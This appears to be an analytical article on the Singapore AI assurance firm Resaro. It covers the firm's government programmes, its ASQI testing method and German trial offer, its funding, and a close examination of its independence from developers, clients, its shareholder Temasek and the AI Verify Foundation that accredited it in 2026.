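Resaro joined Spark, a Singapore government programme run by IMDA that supports young local technology companies and makes it simpler for public bodies to buy from them. The announcement is undated but probably came out between February 2025 and the start of 2026, because it calls Chin Co-CEO, a title she did not yet have that February, and is not among the company's 2026 articles. Chin said that IMDA's financial and technical checks would give buyers more confidence. Resaro calls its Spark status an accreditation, but it relates to buying from the company and is separate from the tester accreditation that followed in October 2026.

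Resaro also tried to build demand by explaining why buyers need outside testing. In February 2026 it published three maps of the field in *Mapping the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, along with the first report in its series with Partnership on AI. The second report covers how people can trust the testers, and the third covers why so few organisations hire them. Resaro led the fourth, which presents ASQI, and launched it at the roundtable on 19 May, attended by about 45 practitioners and a minister of state. Resaro calls the fourth report the second in its collaboration with Partnership on AI, so it may have played a smaller part in the second and third reports.

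The fourth report therefore recommends a method that its main author sells. The report's three case studies come from Resaro's own work. The X-ray project, if it is the one from 2024, began well before the company released ASQI, and the account of it mentions no A-to-E grades. The project supports the general case for testing an AI system in its setting, but it is weak evidence for ASQI in particular.

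In July 2026 the company made a more direct offer to operators of critical infrastructure in Germany, such as energy and water suppliers. Resaro's *KI-Nachweise für Kritische Infrastrukturen* (2026) proposes a six-to-eight-week trial of one AI use case for under €50,000 before tax. The trial begins with a workshop to choose the indicators and match them to the operator's legal duties. Resaro then runs the tests on the operator's premises, so the data stay there, and delivers a report for the operator's risk analysis and legal files. Resaro says the price allows public bodies to order the trial without a formal tender.

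In the leaflet's legal section, Resaro says that the duty already applies. This is true of the German infrastructure and cybersecurity laws it lists, but the leaflet also says that the full EU rules for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure apply only from 2 December 2027. It describes duties to manage risks and keep evidence, but cites no rule requiring an outsider to do the testing. Resaro also says that it works only in the interest of operators, not AI vendors. This can be true of this German offer at most, because Resaro worked on FinMate for the vendor and its TUM partnership is meant to help vendors sell.

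ASQI may become more valuable if it becomes a standard. As of July 2026, Resaro was still drafting it as technical specification TS 104 306 at ETSI, a European standards organisation, where the company was rapporteur (editor of the draft).

### Staff and money

Resaro appears to be small. Built In Singapore's profile lists 17 employees, but that figure may be out of date, since a Built In job advertisement, *Senior AI Engineer*, already gave it in October 2025. It also may not include staff in Munich. Another directory, FounderNest, gives a range of 11 to 50. These figures are not precise enough to show whether the workforce grew after the German office opened.

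Temasek is Resaro's only known backer. How much it invested, what share it owns today and whether anyone else holds shares are not public, and neither are Resaro's revenue and profit. There is no public record of a funding round, which is less surprising because an investor set up the company, and FounderNest lists total funding as "Not available". The price of the German trial is one of the few commercial figures available. Twenty such trials would bring in less than €1 million, so Resaro probably needs them to lead to larger contracts.

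## Resaro's mission and how independent it is

Resaro has described its mission differently over time. An early homepage, Resaro's *approved intelligence*, states the mission as "to ensure the responsible adoption of AI" and calls the work a duty. On its *Our Story* page, Resaro says it made its mission its name, which is "to ensure and assure AI is responsible, safe and robust", and that it helps customers "shift from blind trust to informed trust". By October 2025, a job advertisement on Built In gave a wider aim, "an AI market worthy of trust".

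To ensure that an AI system is safe, a firm must be able to change the system or stop people using it, and a tester can usually do neither. A tester can assure people by giving them evidence, which is what Resaro sells. Resaro made a similar overstatement when it compared AI to tandem skydiving and called itself the "safety harness". A tester is more like the person who checks the harness before the jump.

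"Informed trust" describes the work better, because evidence can also give a client reason not to trust a system. But in several of Resaro's projects only the client has seen the scores, so only the client's trust is informed. For a market to be "worthy of trust", buyers who had never hired Resaro would also have to be able to tell good systems from bad ones, and private test reports don't help them do that.

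In her opening note for the 2025 forum, Chin defined AI assurance as techniques, processes and practices "aimed at providing confidence" that AI systems work as intended. To illustrate the difficulty, she described a data scientist who says a model is interpretable and a governance specialist who says it isn't, when the two have never agreed on what the word means. In her view, assurance has to connect the technical, business and governance sides.

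Chin's definition differs slightly from Partnership on AI's, which is about measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness. That wording allows for a good or bad result, while "providing confidence" could suggest that the result will be good. Chin also talks about reducing the risk of unwanted outcomes, so she probably doesn't mean reassurance, but a firm that sells confidence still has to be willing to tell clients when a system doesn't justify it.

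The company's description of its field has changed as well. Resaro used "mission-critical" from early on, and still used it alone in its note about the May 2025 forum. By 1 September, its entry in IMDA's directory described tools for "dual-use AI systems". On its *Careers* page, Resaro uses both terms, saying it wants to be a trusted voice on mission-critical AI and a "leading dual-use AI assurance provider". The terms mean different things, since software that ranks chest X-rays by urgency can be critical without having any military purpose. The newer term fits the company's move into defence. Resaro also writes on the careers page that assurance "must ultimately serve humanity", but does not say there whether it would refuse to test any kind of weapon.

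### What "independent" has to mean

Resaro nearly always describes itself as "independent", and it has published demanding standards for independence. Its *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* says that car buyers expect test results from bodies "with no stake in the outcome". *A Field Guide to the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, also by Resaro, says that accreditation bodies check that assessors are "competent, impartial, and independent".

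AI assurance has no common rules to turn these words into requirements. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article in the newsletter fathomai, contrasts the field with financial auditing, where detailed rules forbid auditors to audit a company in which they have a financial stake. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told the newsletter that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" at present. The article does not mention Resaro.

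A tester that is independent of the developer can still depend on a client, a shareholder or the body that sets the standards. Resaro's position is different in each case.

### Independence from the developer

Resaro's strongest claim to independence is that other organisations built the systems it tested in the projects described earlier: Tookitaki made FinMate, GovTech made the testimonial tool, and competing vendors made the facial recognition products. Resaro has no rival product to promote. According to the IMDA directory, it also supplies Clarity, its software for making deepfakes, only to evaluators. A company that sells a deepfake detector could otherwise train it on the same kinds of fakes that testers would later use.

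Advising developers makes the separation harder to maintain. Resaro's early services, listed in the OECD catalogue, included advice and training as well as evaluation. If Resaro advised a team on how to control a system and then tested that system, it would partly be checking its own advice, which auditors call a self-review threat. Resaro is not known to have done this.

Selling test software to developers could also make Resaro's outside tests less informative. Resaro says that it builds what it learns from testing into its tools, which developers can use while they work. Resaro's *Pathways* cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Suppose a developer runs 200 of Resaro's questions every week and adjusts a chatbot until it answers them all. If Resaro then used the same questions in an outside test, the chatbot would do well, but the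 result wouldn't show how it handles new ones. Resaro could avoid this by keeping a separate set of questions that developers never see, but it doesn't explain on either page whether it does.

### Independence from the client

Resaro's *Five Flows That Make AI Assurance Work* describes the main business of assurance as "formal, paid engagements" with the organisations that supply, build or use AI. A Resaro job advertisement on Jobera lists government and military bodies among the company's clients.

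How much payment affects Resaro's independence depends on who is paying. A healthcare organisation considering X-ray software wants to know about its faults before buying, so it has good reason to pay for a strict test. Tookitaki, which sells FinMate, benefits from a good result. A vendor that dislikes a result can choose another tester next time, which gives the tester a reason to be lenient. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told fathomai that there will always be a "perception of loss of impartiality" in what he called a pay-for-play business. He proposes that an accreditor check that all testers follow the same rules.

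Under Resaro's ASQI method, the client also chooses which grade is good enough. This is normal in the field, and sensible, since the client knows what the system is for. Chowdhury said she works with clients to define "good" every time because clear standards do not exist yet. But a vendor that pays for the test, helps choose the indicators and sets the pass mark has a lot of influence over the outcome, even if Resaro measures everything honestly. This concern is about incentives, and there is no known accusation that Resaro has softened a result for a client.

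Published rules would help outsiders judge Resaro's independence. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, part of its series with Resaro, recommends that testing firms publish ethical standards and uphold them. It also recommends that professional associations investigate complaints, protect whistleblowers and remove members who break the rules. The site map of Resaro's website lists a privacy policy, terms of use and a legal notice, but no code of ethics or conflict-of-interest policy. The site's 25-entry glossary includes accountability and transparency but not independence. Resaro may well have such rules in its contracts or internal handbooks, where outsiders can't check them.

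### Independence from shareholders

Temasek's role as founder explains part of what Techzi had called unclear, but not who owns Resaro now. No public ownership record has been found, so Temasek may still own all of it, or may have sold shares or given some to staff.

The two work together. On 26 May 2025 they co-hosted the AI Assurance Forum in Singapore, on the theme "Assurance for Rapid AI Adoption". The 35 participants came from government, industry, academia and civil society, and met under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Resaro described the report that followed as a synthesis of the discussion, not a consensus.

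In his welcome address, Chia encouraged investors to ask companies how they controlled model risk and whether they were ready for an audit. He cited Apple's butterfly keyboard, a thin design that failed when dust got into it, as an example of too little testing. The advice is reasonable, but companies that are asked these questions may need to hire a testing company such as Resaro, which Temasek founded.

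A partnership with Temus further links Resaro to Temasek, which established Temus, a digital services company of about 500 people, according to Resaro. Under the 2025 agreement, Temus advises clients on governing and using AI, while Resaro evaluates AI systems as an "independent, third-party" provider. Sutowo Wong, who heads AI and data at Temus, said in TechNode Global's report that the aim was to build trust into development rather than audit AI afterwards. Temus announced the partnership together with an expanded commitment to IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation.

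There is a similar question about Singapore Airlines, whose search assistant Resaro tested, because Temasek is the airline's majority shareholder.

In the earlier toy example, a laboratory owned by the toymaker's owner would not be a third party. If Temasek still owns much of Resaro, a Resaro test of a system built by Temus would be close to that situation. The auditing rule that fathomai describes would not clearly apply, because the rule concerns an auditor's own stake in a client, and here the stake would belong to the auditor's investor.

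Temasek also has good reasons to want honest tests. It loses money if a company it owns relies on faulty AI, though this matters less when that company is selling the system, because the buyer then bears much of the loss. Resaro would also be worth little if buyers stopped believing its reports. All of this is inferred from the companies' relationships, and there is no evidence that Temasek has interfered in a test. Resaro could answer much of the concern by publishing its list of shareholders and stating in each test report whether any of them also own part of the client or vendor.

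### Independence from the body that sets the standards

Resaro is also close to the AI Verify Foundation, which develops testing tools and accredits the firms that use such tools. Resaro calls itself a "founding and premier member" in an undated announcement written after May 2024. There, Shameek Kundu, the Foundation's executive director, confirms that Resaro is a premier member and praises its work on open-source testing.

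The claim to be a founding member is less certain. Rajah & Tann listed seven premier members at the launch in June 2023, including Aicadium, where Chin and Liu had worked, but not Resaro. The Foundation also had more than 60 general members, whom the law firm did not name. Resaro could have been a general member from the start and become a premier member later. It would then be both a founding member and a premier member, but not a founding premier member, which is how readers could easily understand the company's phrase.

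As a premier member, Resaro helps set the direction of AI Verify, the Foundation's main testing tool, if premier members still have the role planned for them at the launch.

It has also helped build the tools. For version 2.0 of the AI Verify toolkit, Resaro contributed new testing algorithms, simplified the installation and worked on making it easier to use. It was also a design partner for Project Moonshot, the Foundation's toolkit for testing large language models, and tried out early versions. Moonshot is modular, so testing firms can add their own benchmarks and measures for a particular use. A firm that knows the toolkit this well has an advantage over competitors, although anyone can inspect and use the open-source code.

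The Foundation's parent, IMDA, also supports Resaro through the Spark programme and by listing Clarity in its directory with a Resaro contact. In Europe, Resaro edits the draft standard based on its own ASQI method. Its Chief Trust Officer was chairing the committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act when he joined the company.

### What the 2026 accreditation checked

Resaro's accreditation by the Foundation is the closest thing to an outside check on the company. Resaro was in the first group of five accredited firms, announced on 14 October 2026, with AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore and Vulcan, according to Chee. The programme is for firms that test generative AI applications as a service, so it presumably does not cover Resaro's work on facial recognition or drone detection.

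The AI Verify Foundation considers a firm's testing skill, track record, finances, operations and line of business, and also looks for a commitment to do business in Singapore. It warns buyers that an accredited firm's test covers only an agreed set of risks at one point in time. New kinds of risk, differences between the test and real use, and problems from connecting a system to other companies' software may need separate attention. The test does not cover later changes to the system, and buyers are still responsible for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

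None of the accreditation criteria the Foundation published before the first awards covers who owns the testing firm, how much of its income comes from one client, or whether it has advised the developers whose systems it tests. The Foundation could have added others later, but on the day of the awards Chee mentioned only competence, track record, ability to deliver and finances. Resaro's own field guide sets a standard of "competent, impartial, and independent", and the accreditation is evidence only of competence.

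Resaro's membership also casts doubt on its accreditation, which the Foundation awarded through a process it calls "independent", because Resaro helps steer the Foundation's work and build its tools. The assessors may have worked with Resaro's staff, and may find Resaro's methods convincing partly because the Foundation's tools resemble them. The Foundation also offers accredited firms introductions to potential customers, so a favourable decision is worth money. No known critic has made this argument about Resaro in print, but it follows from the membership and the benefits of accreditation.

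The reply is that a young field can't separate its toolmakers from its testers. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told fathomai that there are no hard standards yet for what counts as sufficient testing. The people who know most about this are often the testers themselves. If the Foundation refused to accredit anyone who had contributed to its tools, it would lose either experienced contributors or experienced testers. The Foundation also consults widely. More than 20 companies that use or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, advised on the toolkit for testing AI agents that IMDA launched on the day of the awards.

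This is a good defence of Resaro's work on the tools, but a weaker one of the accreditation decision. The Foundation can accept code from a member and still have that member's application judged by people with no ties to it. It may already do so, but neither its programme page nor Chee says who assesses applicants, whether members take part, or how many firms applied and failed. Because accreditation lasts 12 months, Resaro will have to apply again by October 2027. The Foundation says renewals will reflect any changes to the programme's scope and standards, so it could add a check on independence by then.
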